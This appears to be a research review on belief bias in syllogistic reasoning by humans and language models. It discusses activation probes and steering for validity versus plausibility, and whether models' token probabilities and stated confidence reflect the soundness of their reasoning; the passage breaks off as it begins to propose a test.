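In formal logic, a researcher can vary an argument's validity and the truth of its conclusion independently. An invalid argument can have a true conclusion, and a valid argument with a false premise can have a false one. Anyone who judges arguments by whether they believe the conclusion will wrongly accept the first kind and reject the second. Such arguments are therefore a good test of whether people and models distinguish validity from truth. They don't test soundness, since many of the valid ones have false premises.

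### Belief bias in people

Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, gave 24 students short passages in the style of news articles. Each contained a syllogism, an argument with two premises and a conclusion about three categories. The students had to assume the passage was true and decide whether the conclusion followed.

In one valid syllogism, no cigarettes are inexpensive but some addictive things are, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. Swapping "cigarettes" and "addictive things" throughout leaves the argument valid, but the conclusion is now that some cigarettes are not addictive, which few people believe. To make invalid versions, Evans and colleagues kept the same kind of premises and swapped the two terms in the conclusion. If no addictive things are inexpensive and some cigarettes are, it doesn't follow that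 some addictive things are not cigarettes.

They repeated the experiment twice with other students. The table gives the percentage of conclusions that students accepted:

| | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (24 students) | 92% | 46% | 92% | 8% |
| Second experiment (64 students) | 86% | 62% | 66% | 13% |
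| Third experiment (32 students) | 91% | 53% | 67% | 6% |

In the first experiment, students accepted believable conclusions equally often whether or not they were valid. In the third experiment, students had stricter instructions to say yes only if the conclusion followed logically, but the bias toward believable conclusions remained.

Belief affected the invalid arguments more than the valid ones. *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning* (Newstead, Pollard and colleagues) describes two main explanations. On the selective scrutiny account, people check the logic only when they don't believe the conclusion. On the misinterpreted necessity account, people misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily. The premises about cigarettes leave open whether some addictive things are not cigarettes, and someone who thinks a conclusion only has to be possible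 may fall back on what they already believe.

*Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) reanalysed 22 studies with 993 participants and found that people generally aren't better at telling valid from invalid arguments when the conclusions are unbelievable, contrary to what most theories imply, although this depends on the person's reasoning ability. Mostly, a believable conclusion makes people more willing to call an argument valid, whether or not it is. Someone who accepts nearly every argument with a believable conclusion will accept valid and invalid ones at similar rates, even if the valid ones seem stronger to them.

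In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) found that earlier language models, including GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, also tended to call an argument valid when its conclusion was believable.

### Measuring the bias in newer models

To find out where the bias comes from, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, studied ten open models with between 4 and 32 billion parameters. They built 1,280 syllogisms from ten sets of related terms, such as labradors, dogs and canines. Half have conclusions that are true in the real world, which they call plausible, and about 42% are valid:

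| | True conclusion | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | All labradors are canines. All labradors are dogs. So some dogs are canines. | All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. So some dogs are cats. |
| **Invalid** | No dogs are cats. No canines are cats. So some dogs are canines. | All dogs are labradors. Some labradors are not canines. So no dogs are canines. |

The models had to call each argument valid or invalid. Bertolazzi and colleagues define the content effect, CE, as

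CE = ½ [(A(valid, true) − A(valid, false)) + (A(invalid, false) − A(invalid, true))]

where A is the model's accuracy on arguments of each kind, and "true" and "false" refer to the conclusion. A model that judged only by the conclusion would have a CE of 1, and a model whose accuracy didn't depend on the conclusion would have a CE of 0.

| | Qwen2.5-32B, verdict only | Qwen2.5-32B, chain of thought | Qwen3-14B, verdict only | Qwen3-14B, chain of thought |
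|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, true conclusion | 100.0% | 98.7% | 97.3% | 95.3% |
| Valid, false conclusion | 60.9% | 93.1% | 60.9% | 92.5% |
| Invalid, true conclusion | 67.5% | 86.6% | 90.8% | 99.1% |
| Invalid, false conclusion | 98.0% | 100.0% | 97.1% | 99.9% |
| Content effect | 0.348 | 0.096 | 0.213 | 0.014 |

For Qwen2.5-32B without a chain of thought, CE is (0.391 + 0.305) / 2 = 0.348. Writing out the reasoning first cut this to 0.096. For Qwen3-14B, it cut CE from 0.213 to 0.014. (The accuracies in the last column imply 0.018, and the paper's appendix gives 0.017, but all three are close to zero.) Nine of the ten models became less biased when they reasoned first. The exception was Qwen3-32B, which already had the smallest CE and stayed at about 0.06.

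### Two similar directions

We can think of a network's activations at each layer as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Bertolazzi and colleagues looked for a direction in this space that corresponds to validity. They recorded the activations at the last token before the verdict and calculated

validity direction = average activations for "valid" − average activations for "invalid"

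They calculated a plausibility direction the same way from a different task, in which the models judged single statements such as "All evergreens are pines" to be true or false.

Both directions control the models' verdicts. Bertolazzi and colleagues added the validity direction to a model's activations when it was about to answer "invalid" and subtracted it when it was about to answer "valid". This flipped nearly every verdict when done in the late layers and almost none in the early layers. The plausibility direction had the same effect on judgements of truth.

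The validity and plausibility directions are also similar. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. For the two models in the table, it was between 0.48 and 0.64 according to the paper's text, or between 0.53 and 0.64 according to a figure caption. Bertolazzi and colleagues also compared validity with two control concepts: whether a request is harmless, and whether one word names a broader category than another, as "trees" does for "pines". Those similarities were far lower, all between −0.17 and 0.13.

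Adding or subtracting the plausibility direction also changed verdicts about validity, and doing the same with the validity direction changed verdicts about truth. In nine of the ten models, there was at least one layer where this flipped more than three quarters of the verdicts.

Finally, models whose directions for validity and plausibility were more similar tended to be more biased. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, a 0.1 increase in similarity was associated with an increase of about 0.056 in the content effect, after controlling for whether the model reasoned first. Bertolazzi and colleagues conclude that models conflate validity with plausibility because they represent the two similarly. They suspect the cause is the training text, where most valid arguments also have true premises.

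### Could both directions mean "yes"?

Reasoning first nearly removes the bias. If similar representations cause the bias, reasoning first should also make the directions less similar, but Bertolazzi and colleagues found no significant difference in similarity between the two conditions (p = 0.625). With only ten models, they could have missed a modest change, though even that would contrast sharply with the large drop in bias.

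One possible explanation is that both directions mostly carry a general signal for a favourable verdict. The activations come from just before the model writes "valid" or "true", and both words express approval. A shared "yes" signal would make the directions similar and let each one flip verdicts in the other task. It would also remain after a chain of thought, since the model still has to say "valid" or "invalid" at the end.

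The control concepts don't rule this out. They show that the similarity doesn't come merely from choosing between two labels, and the category task used the same vocabulary as the syllogisms. But "hypernym" (the broader category) is no more of a "yes" than "hyponym" (the narrower one). "Harmless" is more favourable than "harmful", but calling a request harmless means approving of it, not agreeing with a claim. A better control would be an unrelated yes-or-no question, such as whether a sentence has more than six words. Another would be to ask whether the argument is flawed, so that "yes" means invalid. A direction for validity should then still point towards the valid arguments, while a direction for "yes" should point towards the invalid ones.

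A shared signal can persist while the bias disappears because the verdict also depends on the strength of the logical evidence. Suppose a model says "valid" when a score is above zero, and a true conclusion adds 0.5 to the score while a false one subtracts 0.5. If the model must answer immediately, the logic of a hard syllogism might add or subtract only 0.3, so belief decides the verdict. After a written derivation, the logic might add or subtract 2, so belief still shifts the score by 0.5 but can't change the verdict. The activations of Qwen2.5-32B are consistent with this explanation. With a chain of thought, the activations for "valid" and "invalid" form tighter groups, further from the boundary between them.

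The way Bertolazzi and colleagues sorted the arguments could also have made the directions more similar. They grouped arguments by the model's verdict, whether or not it was correct, because they wanted to study what the model takes to be valid. But a biased model is more likely to call an argument valid when its conclusion is true. Judging from Qwen2.5-32B's accuracies when it answered at once, 67% of the arguments it called valid had true conclusions, compared with 38% of those it called invalid. If the same was true of the arguments used to calculate the direction, some of the difference between the two groups' averages reflects the truth of the conclusions. This could help explain why more biased models have more similar directions.

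It can't be the main source of the similarity, though, because the directions remain about as similar with a chain of thought, where the two shares are 53% and 49% and the groups are nearly balanced. The shared "yes" signal better explains that result. If that explanation is right, we learn more from the experiment about how models express a verdict than about whether they represent validity separately.

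### Steering models away from the bias

Bertolazzi and colleagues also tried to remove the bias without a chain of thought. They took the average activations over all arguments in the validity task and subtracted the average over all statements in the truth task. The resulting vector should point from judging truth towards judging validity. They multiplied it by 1.5 and added it to the activations at one layer while the models judged the syllogisms.

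| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Content effect before | Content effect after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81.62% | 82.21% | 0.348 | 0.072 |
| Qwen3-14B | 86.54% | 96.70% | 0.213 | 0.043 |

Qwen2.5-32B made almost as many mistakes as before, but its mistakes no longer depended much on the conclusion. Reducing this bias therefore didn't make the model much better at logic, whereas a chain of thought raised its accuracy to 94.6%.

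The result for Qwen3-14B would be more important. The added vector is the same for every argument, so it contains no information about which ones are valid. If it raises accuracy by ten points, the model must already have had information about validity that it wasn't using in its verdicts. But the new accuracy, 96.70%, is identical to the one reported for the same model with a chain of thought, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. The appendix gives a different chain-of-thought accuracy, 98.47%, which adds to the doubt. Bertolazzi and colleagues also chose the layer by how well the intervention worked there, so part of the gain might not carry over to new arguments.

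*Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Valentino, Kim et al., 2025) provides separate evidence from tests of eight models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, on about 16,000 syllogisms. Linear probes could read both validity and plausibility from the activations, most clearly about three quarters of the way through the network. Valentino and colleagues then calculated a steering direction by subtracting the average activations for wrong verdicts from the average for correct ones.

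Steering with a fixed amount of this direction raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 1B from 58.2% to 73.6% but did not improve accuracy in two of the other models. In one of them, Llama 3.2 3B, steering one way generally improved accuracy on valid arguments, and steering the other way improved it on invalid ones. We would expect this if the direction makes a model more likely to say "valid", just as believable conclusions make people more likely to judge an argument valid.

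Valentino and colleagues' measure of the content effect also makes such a shift look like a reduction in bias. It includes the difference in accuracy between valid and invalid arguments, so a model that called everything valid would have a large content effect even if it ignored the conclusions. Bertolazzi and colleagues' formula would give that model a content effect of 0.

For the two models that didn't respond, Valentino and colleagues chose the direction of steering separately for each argument. Their method, K-CAST, works as follows:

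1. Store the model's activations for a set of training arguments, along with whether each one is really valid.
2. For a new argument, find the stored arguments with the most similar activations.
3. If most of these are valid, steer the model towards "valid". Otherwise, steer it towards "invalid".

K-CAST raised Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy from 77.8% to 92.6% but left Qwen2.5 3B's unchanged at 85.3%. The Llama result is stronger evidence of separate representation than the similarity of two directions. The stored labels indicate whether each argument is actually valid, not how the model answered, and the arguments pair both valid and invalid reasoning with both plausible and implausible conclusions. A method that detected only believable conclusions therefore could not have done this well. Llama's activations evidently distinguished valid from invalid arguments better than its answers did.

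Models may represent validity separately from truth by recognising familiar argument forms. The training and test arguments seem to come from the same list of forms, such as "All A are B, all B are C, so all A are C". A new argument of this form could have activations close to those of stored examples, whether or not the model can work out that the conclusion follows. Recognising a form is a legitimate way to judge validity, because validity depends on form, but it would not help with forms missing from the training set. Testing the method on such forms would show how far the ability extends.

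The fixed steering directions transferred unevenly to other logic problems. On ProntoQA, a test of deductions from several premises, steering raised accuracy from 49.6% to 53.6% for Llama 3.2 1B and from 53.6% to 56.4% for Qwen2.5 7B, but lowered it from 62.2% to 52.2% for Gemma 2 9B.

### Probes for individual steps

A syllogism has only one inference, while a chain of thought may have dozens. Chen, Hu and Hong (2026), in *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained linear probes to predict whether the next step is true. Each training example consists of a question, the steps so far and a next step labeled true or false. For the question of whether coral is an animal or a plant, the true step is that coral polyps catch plankton with their tentacles, and the false one is that they perform photosynthesis using yellow algae.

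The probes read the output of individual attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information from one token to another. The best probes, mostly in the middle layers, were right up to 85% of the time. Unlike Monte Carlo labels, Chen and colleagues' labels are based on the steps themselves, so a false step can be labeled bad even if the solution later reaches the right answer.

But the false step about coral also points to the wrong answer, that coral is a plant, so a probe could classify it correctly by detecting where the solution is heading. In Chen and colleagues' illustration, the next step on the wrong path is that plants get energy from photosynthesis, which is true and is a bad step only because it leads to the wrong answer. They don't report separate results for false steps in solutions with right answers, which would show whether the probes depend on where the solution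 is heading.

Labels for truth also don't identify invalid steps that lead to true statements. Striking out the sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct, but the method is invalid. Catching this mistake requires a label for whether the method justifies the statement.

Chen and colleagues combined the most useful attention heads into a predictor that gives a probability. They tested it on final answers to questions without a chain of thought, and it was well calibrated. For LLaMA2-13B, its expected calibration error was between 0.018 and 0.037 on four sets of questions, and its AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.94. These results make it a promising way to estimate c, but they don't show that its probabilities for steps are calibrated.

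They also used the predictor to choose among possible next steps as a model wrote its solution. This raised LLaMA2-13B's average accuracy on five sets of questions from 57.2% to 58.7%. Choosing at random among the same candidates did worse, so the predictor was useful, but this test again measured the share of right answers.

#### Newer probes

Some newer probes are trained on labels that record whether a model's reasoning succeeded. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a probe that used only the activations at the first step predicted success with an AUROC of 0.787, which was 98% of the performance of a probe that used the whole solution. For a small DeepSeek reasoning model, the first-step AUROC was 0.686.

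The paper treats this as a sign that the model is aware of its errors from the start. But a model that will go wrong at step five hasn't yet made that mistake at step one. The probe may instead be detecting that the question is hard, since the activations also contain information about the question. To check that the signal was hidden, the researchers compared the probe with a classifier given only the words of the first step. That comparison can't rule out difficulty, because the classifier wasn't given the question. Comparing several attempts at the same question would rule it out, because the difficulty would be the same for all of them.

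*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) compares three kinds of label: whether the final answer is right, how often continuations from each point reach the right answer, and the first point from which the model can no longer recover. The third label marks a particular place in the reasoning, but it still depends on the answer, and the study looks for that place in solutions with wrong answers. Someone who reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the sixes never passes such a point, because the right answer can still be reached from every step.

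*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) copied activations from a model's chain of thought into a second run in which the model answered directly. On average, 17% of the activations produced the right answer for Llama 3.1 8B and 28% for Qwen2.5 7B. The paper then trained probes to predict which activations would do this. This tests whether the activations help the model solve the problem, but a lucky shortcut could help as much as a valid step.

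### What a probe would have to show

A probe meant to detect sound reasoning can score perfectly by detecting only whether the answer is right, if every sound solution in the test set has a right answer and every flawed one has a wrong answer. As with confidence scores, only discordant cases, such as flawed solutions with right answers, can reveal this, no matter how many other solutions the researcher collects.

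Even when a test set includes discordant cases, a probe can fail on them and still have high overall accuracy. On ProcessBench, a probe that detected only whether the answer was right would classify the reasoning correctly in roughly 85% of solutions, but it would miss all 521 flawed solutions with right answers. The AUROC among solutions with right answers is a better measure, because the same probe would score 0.5.

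The flawed and sound solutions also have to look alike in other ways, or a probe may detect those other differences instead. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), probes distinguished deductive, inductive and abductive problems with 100% accuracy, and a statistical test confirmed that this wasn't chance. But the three kinds of problem came in different formats, which fully explained the result, and the model didn't reason differently about them. The data for Sun and colleagues' probes for planted flaws did include right answers with bad reasoning, but the probes may have learned to recognise shuffled text or pompous language.

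Another danger is that a probe may only be reading the answer or verdict a model is about to give. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) avoids this by testing a probe only on cases where the model gave the wrong answer. The probe still found the correct value 73.9% of the time, about 37 times as often as chance. The experiment did not examine whether the model's reasoning was valid.

Even a probe that passed would show only that the information is present, because a probe can find information that the model doesn't use (*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, 2026). Steering can show that a direction affects what a model does, but a direction that means "yes" will also flip verdicts about validity. To show that a model uses a separate representation of validity, a researcher would need to find a direction that makes the model reject flawed reasoning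 without changing its judgement of the answer.

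## What do a model's confidence reports track?

Reading validity from activations requires access to a model's internals, which most users don't have. They can ask the model how confident it is, or look at the probabilities it assigns to its words if the developer makes these available. Researchers have mostly judged both signals by how well they predict correct answers, so it is less clear whether either reflects the quality of the reasoning.

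### Do token probabilities depend on the reasoning?

*PiCSAR* (2026) ranks a model's solutions by two scores that it calls reasoning confidence and answer confidence. It adds them together:

log p(reasoning, answer | question) = log p(reasoning | question) + log p(answer | question, reasoning)

Choosing solutions this way raised accuracy on AIME 2024 by 11.7 points. Despite its name, the first score measures how likely the model was to write exactly that text, not v. If a flawless derivation has 200 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.9, the whole text has a probability below one in a billion, because the model could have worded the same argument in many other ways. Such a score can help compare solutions, but it may favour one just because its wording is predictable.

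In January 2026, researchers tested whether scores of this kind depend on how the steps connect. Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini each wrote ten solutions to every problem, and the researchers used a score to pick one. They averaged the results for three scores: the mean log-probability of the tokens, the entropy (spread) of the next-token probabilities, and self-certainty, which measures how concentrated those probabilities are. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025) proposed self-certainty in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*.

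Normally, the model computes each token's probability from the question and all the text so far. To hide the links between steps, the researchers let it see only the current step, so that the first score became

(1/n) × the sum of log p(token | earlier tokens in the same step)

where n is the number of tokens in the solution. In a milder version, the model could also see the question. In other tests, the researchers shuffled the sentences or had a model with only 0.5 billion parameters compute the probabilities. The table shows how often the chosen solution to a MATH problem had the right answer:

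| What the score is computed from | Qwen | Llama | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original solution | 95.6% | 46.2% | 49.6% |
| Each step and the question | 95.4% | 39.4% | 46.2% |
| Each step alone | 95.6% | 36.4% | 43.8% |
| The solution with its sentences shuffled | 95.6% | 41.4% | 48.8% |
| The original solution, using the much smaller model | 95.0% | 36.8% | 44.0% |

Hiding everything but the current step hardly changed Qwen's results, but most of Qwen's solutions were probably right, so almost any choice would have worked about as well. Llama lost 5 to 10 points. Whether that loss is small depends on how often a randomly chosen Llama solution would have been right. If that was 36% of the time, hiding the rest removed the whole benefit of the score.

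The researchers conclude that these scores mostly capture fluency and familiar answer formats. The paper's main tables and appendix give different figures for some accuracies, especially on grade-school problems, but the self-certainty figures are consistent and support a modest version of the claim. Averaged over the three models and five problem sets, choosing by self-certainty gave a right answer 58.6% of the time with the original solutions and 57.3% with the shuffled ones. Self-certainty therefore depends very little on the order of the argument. False statements could still affect it, since shuffling changes only the order of the statements.

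To isolate the links between steps, the researchers proposed subtracting part of the masked score from the original:

contrastive score = original score − 0.5 × masked score

A step that looks just as likely out of context gets less credit under this rule. The paper's text reports a small improvement in accuracy, but its table shows the contrastive version of self-certainty scoring slightly below the ordinary version on all five sets of problems, averaging 57.9%. Shuffling lowered the contrastive version's accuracy by 1.0 points and the ordinary version's by 1.3, so the contrastive version wasn't more sensitive to order.

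#### Confidence over the course of a solution

Averaging a model's confidence over a whole solution hides where the model was uncertain. In *Confidence over Time*, Mao, Venkat and colleagues criticise methods that reduce a long chain of thought to one number, because that number is sensitive to the chain's length and does not reliably distinguish correct reasoning from confidently stated errors.

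Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, used the whole sequence of confidence values instead. At each position i, they took the model's 20 most probable tokens and calculated

cᵢ = −(1/20) × [log Pᵢ(1) + log Pᵢ(2) + … + log Pᵢ(20)]

This measure is high when the model puts nearly all its probability on a few tokens, because the other tokens' probabilities then have large negative logarithms. With two tokens instead of 20, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 would give 0.69, while 0.99 and 0.01 would give 2.31.

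Liu and colleagues trained a small network, NeuralConf, to predict from the last 2,048 of these values whether a solution's final answer was right. The network was not given the question or the text. On new questions, it predicted correctness better than a simple summary of the confidence near the end of the solution. Weighting each solution's vote by its NeuralConf score also picked the right answer more often than a plain majority vote. The difficulty of the question can't explain that gain, because all the solutions in a vote answer the same question.

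So the shape of the confidence sequence contains information about the answer, but the experiment doesn't show whether it also contains information about the validity of the steps. NeuralConf learned only from final answers, so its training would count a solution that confidently strikes out the sixes in 16/64 as a success, because the result, 1/4, is correct. The information was also concentrated near the end of the solution, where a model settles on its answer, while an invalid step can occur anywhere.

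#### Why reasoning inflates the answer's probability

When a model finishes reasoning, the text often already contains the answer. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) studies the effect of this in models that answer questions about images. In one example, the correct length is 2 inches but the model answers 3. Its probability for "3" rises sharply as the reasoning converges on that answer, and ends up higher than when the model answers without reasoning.

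Welch and colleagues call this implicit answer conditioning. Chain of thought usually made the models more accurate, but it also made the probabilities of their answer tokens worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. A version of Qwen trained to reason at length showed the same pattern more strongly. The extra text itself is unlikely to be the cause, because longer chains of thought tended to go with lower confidence.

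Suppose a model answers a question ten times, concluding A six times and B four times. After each chain of thought, its token-probability confidence in the answer it has just argued for is 0.99, whether that answer is A or B, although at most one of them is right. The share of attempts that end in A, 0.6, is a more sensible estimate of c. Welch and colleagues found that agreement between ten attempts stayed reliable when the models reasoned, and often became more reliable.

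After a chain of thought, the probability of the answer mostly measures whether the answer matches the working. That could help catch a model that argues for option D and then answers A, but it measures neither c nor v. Agreement between attempts is closer to c but is still weak evidence about v, since ten solutions that all strike out the sixes would agree perfectly despite the invalid step.

### What does a stated confidence predict?

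Asking a model to state its confidence as a number avoids relying on the probability it assigns to an answer that is already settled. In Kumaran's *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), models answered a question and then rated their confidence in the answer. Kumaran later showed them the question and their answer again, and had them either commit to the answer, which a fictitious user would then see, or abstain with "I don't know". The models had no information about this choice when they rated their confidence.

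Kumaran then compared how well the confidence predicted the two outcomes:

gap = AUROC for commitment − AUROC for correctness

Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating scale, the average gap was 0.16. The gap was also positive in 15 of 16 tests of four reasoning models, including Gemini Flash 3 and Kimi K2. The average gap was close to zero for token-probability confidence.

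A gap like this doesn't by itself show that stated confidence measures something other than c. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model states 0.9 for half its answers and 0.6 for the rest. It commits to all the answers at 0.9 and abstains on all those at 0.6. Its confidence predicts its choices perfectly, so the AUROC for commitment is 1. The AUROC for correctness is only 0.70, a gap of 0.30, because some answers at 0.9 are wrong and many at 0.6 are right.

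Kumaran recognises this problem and tries to rule it out. In the four models that answered without reasoning, token-probability confidence was the better predictor of correctness. Kumaran therefore subtracted the part of the stated confidence that token probabilities could explain, and tested what remained. If stated confidence were just a noisy estimate of c, the remainder should have been noise. Instead, it still predicted commitment, while its AUROC for correctness was about 0.5. The table gives these results along with those of linear probes on the activations of Gemma 4 31B:

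| Predictor | AUROC for correctness | AUROC for commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, minus what token probabilities explain (median of eight tests) | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Token-probability confidence, minus what stated confidence explains (median of eight tests) | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Probe just after the answer | 0.66 | 0.94 |

The probe for commitment reads the activations before the model has seen the choice between committing and abstaining, so it can't be detecting a "yes" that the model is about to write. That was a possible explanation for the validity direction in Bertolazzi and colleagues' experiments. The directions for correctness and commitment were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of −0.01. After removing the component shared with token probabilities, Kumaran pushed Gemma's activations in the direction of low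 stated confidence, and the model abstained more often.

Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects how ready the model is to stand by its answer. It could instead be the model's poor estimate of c. For example, a model might overrate its answers about famous people and commit to them for that reason. Its confidence would then predict its choices better than it predicts whether its answers are correct, even after subtracting the token probabilities. Kumaran accepts that a badly calibrated estimate can still count as confidence, and the experiments don't clearly separate the two readings. On either reading, someone who takes the number as the chance that the answer is right will often be misled.

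The experiments didn't include labels for the reasoning, so they don't show whether confidence falls when a model reaches a right answer through a bad argument. Readiness to commit can't substitute for v, because a model could be entirely ready to commit to 1/4 after striking out the sixes.

#### Confidence as a summary of the written reasoning

A model's stated confidence may come partly from the text it has just written. In *Read Your Own Mind* (Podolak and Verma, 2025), a DeepSeek reasoning model with 32 billion parameters answered 270 questions with different amounts of reasoning. The AUROC of its stated confidence for predicting whether an answer was right rose from 0.56 with no reasoning to 0.88 with long reasoning. On simple factual questions, about 200 tokens of reasoning raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84 but barely improved accuracy.

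Podolak and Verma then gave the chain of thought to a second model and had it predict the first model's answer and confidence. The predicted confidence was very similar to the first model's. They suggest that the first model has no hidden estimate to draw on, and that its stated confidence summarises the alternatives that came up while it was reasoning. In their illustration, a model asked where Charles Babbage was born suggests Cambridge, considers London, returns to Cambridge and states 80% confidence.

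The second model's success shows that the text contains enough information to produce the number, but not that the first model lacked other information. An AUROC of 0.66 without any reasoning suggests that it had some. But if Podolak and Verma are even partly right, their finding matters for v, because a model that wavers between two answers will state a lower confidence whether or not its arguments are good, while one that goes straight to the answer by an invalid step will show no doubt.

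#### Asking a model to review its reasoning

In *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2026), Mei, Zhang and colleagues asked a reasoning model for an answer and its confidence in that answer, then gave its chain of thought to a fresh session and asked how likely the answer was to be right. One version of the second prompt was neutral. Two others told the model to find flaws, and one of these also left out the original confidence.

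In one example, the model had to name the year the artist Jasper Johns commissioned a work from Richard Serra. It guessed 1961 from the two men's biographies and stated 75% confidence. On review, it criticised the reasoning as guesswork and lowered its confidence to 20%. The correct year was 1969.

On average across the models, the neutral review made calibration slightly worse, while the two reviews aimed at finding flaws made it better. Those two helped most on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. They improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

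These results don't show that the reviews found real flaws. The models were already badly overconfident, often stating more than 85% confidence in wrong answers, so anything that lowered their confidence across the board would have improved calibration on hard questions. A prompt that asks for flaws may have that effect. We would need to know whether confidence fell more when the reasoning was flawed than when it was sound. On StrategyQA, an easier set of questions, the harshest review made calibration slightly worse, which fits a general lowering of confidence.

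The review also lowers confidence in the answer because of a criticism of the reasoning. If the guess had happened to be 1969, the criticism would have been just as fair, but confidence in a correct answer would have dropped to 20%. Asking for a second number, for confidence in the reasoning, would have let the model report the criticism separately.

Mei and colleagues also report that more reasoning makes models more overconfident on SimpleQA. This doesn't necessarily contradict Podolak and Verma's finding, because the two studies made different comparisons and used different measures. Mei and colleagues compared low, medium and high amounts of reasoning and measured calibration error, while Podolak and Verma started from no reasoning and measured AUROC. A model can get better at ranking its answers by confidence and still report confidence that is too high. In Podolak and Verma's experiment,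 the average confidence for wrong answers fell only to about 80%.

### Asking about the steps

In one of their prompts, Mei and colleagues asked for a confidence level at every step, but they scored only the confidence in the answer. They call for benchmarks that measure calibration at intermediate steps.

*Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution* estimates confidence in each step without asking the model to report it. The method compares a solution with the structure that correct solutions share, gives high confidence to steps that fit, and flags those that don't. It works for closed models because it needs only their output text. But it measures how typical a step is of correct solutions, so a popular shortcut could score higher than a valid but original step.

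#### Confidence in each piece of evidence

Ishii, Inoue and colleagues (2025) scored answers and the evidence for them separately in *Fine-grained Confidence Estimation for Spurious Correctness Detection in Large Language Models*. They used 1,000 Japanese questions that each require two or three facts. The models wrote each fact as a triplet, such as (Tokyo Tower, height, 333m), and then gave the answer.

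In an illustration by Ishii and colleagues, a model is asked whether Akira Kurosawa or Quentin Tarantino won an Academy Award first. It correctly answers Kurosawa, but gives 1980 as the year of his first award and 1994 as Tarantino's. The dataset gives 1951 for Kurosawa. The answer gets a confidence of 0.8, while the claim about Kurosawa gets only 0.3.

They tried asking for the numbers directly, but their best all-round method was to sample ten responses and count how often each answer and triplet appeared. To find right answers that rested on wrong evidence, they used the lowest confidence among the triplets. The table shows the AUROC for finding these cases:

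| Score used | Phi-4 | GPT-4.1-mini | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the answer | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| One stated confidence for all the evidence | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Lowest confidence in a single fact | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.69 |

The middle row can't be compared fairly with the others, because its numbers come from asking the model for its confidence, while the others come from repeated sampling. When Ishii and colleagues used stated confidence throughout, confidence in the evidence still did better than confidence in the answer for every model. So, at least for facts, asking a model about the support for its answer gives information that its confidence in the answer leaves out.

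However, the stated numbers were poorly calibrated, with an expected calibration error for single facts of about 0.3 for GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 4 Maverick and 0.5 for Phi-4. Sampling also misses some errors, because a model can repeat the same mistake every time. Ishii and colleagues examined 90 wrong facts that had appeared in all ten samples and found that almost half were numbers close to the right one, such as 1873 instead of 1871.

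Asking for evidence and answer together also changed the models' confidence in their answers. Compared with asking for the answer alone, it reduced calibration error from 0.23 to 0.17 for GPT-4.1-mini and from 0.42 to 0.24 for Llama 4 Maverick, but raised it slightly for Phi-4.

This method tests whether premises are true, which is only part of soundness. The triplets don't include the step from the two dates to the conclusion. A model that listed both dates correctly and then wrongly picked the later one would get full marks for its evidence.

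#### Scoring steps or the whole response

Mavi, Jaroria and Sun (2025), in *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks*, trained a Llama model with 11 billion parameters to solve grade-school problems from GSM8K with a calculator, and had GPT-5 label its intermediate steps as well as its answers. In 60 of 879 test problems, the model reached the right answer despite at least one wrong step. In one, it assumed that two people were 5 and 15 years old, though the question didn't give their ages. The answer was still right because it depended only on the sum of the ages, which was correct.

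Mavi and colleagues compared ways of scoring a response as a whole or one step at a time. In the second case, one suspicious step was enough to flag the response. The table shows how many of the 60 cases some of the methods flagged, worked out from the paper's percentages:

| Source of the confidence | Whole response | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own stated confidence | 3 | 0 |
| The original Llama model, as a separate judge | 8 | 24 |
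| GPT-4.1-mini, as a separate judge | 30 | 18 |
| A Llama model trained to predict errors | 22 | 36 |
| Self-certainty | 8 | 13 |

The model's own confidence reports were nearly useless here and little better elsewhere. Using them, Mavi and colleagues never detected more than 13% of all responses with flawed reasoning unless they flagged every response, and the reports' AUROC was about 0.55. The model seems to have stated high confidence in almost every case, so the problem isn't specifically a failure to separate confidence in its reasoning from confidence in its answers. The model is also small, and its training on these problems may have made its reports worse.

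Checking solutions step by step helped most of the methods, but GPT-4.1-mini caught fewer cases that way. The counts don't include false alarms. A judge that flags more right answers will catch more of the 60 cases even if it can't tell sound solutions from flawed ones, so an AUROC computed only on right answers would have been more informative. The best method was trained on labelled errors, so its result is evidence about what training can achieve rather than what the original model could report.

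### A test with two numbers

To find out whether a model can report v separately from c, a researcher could do the following:

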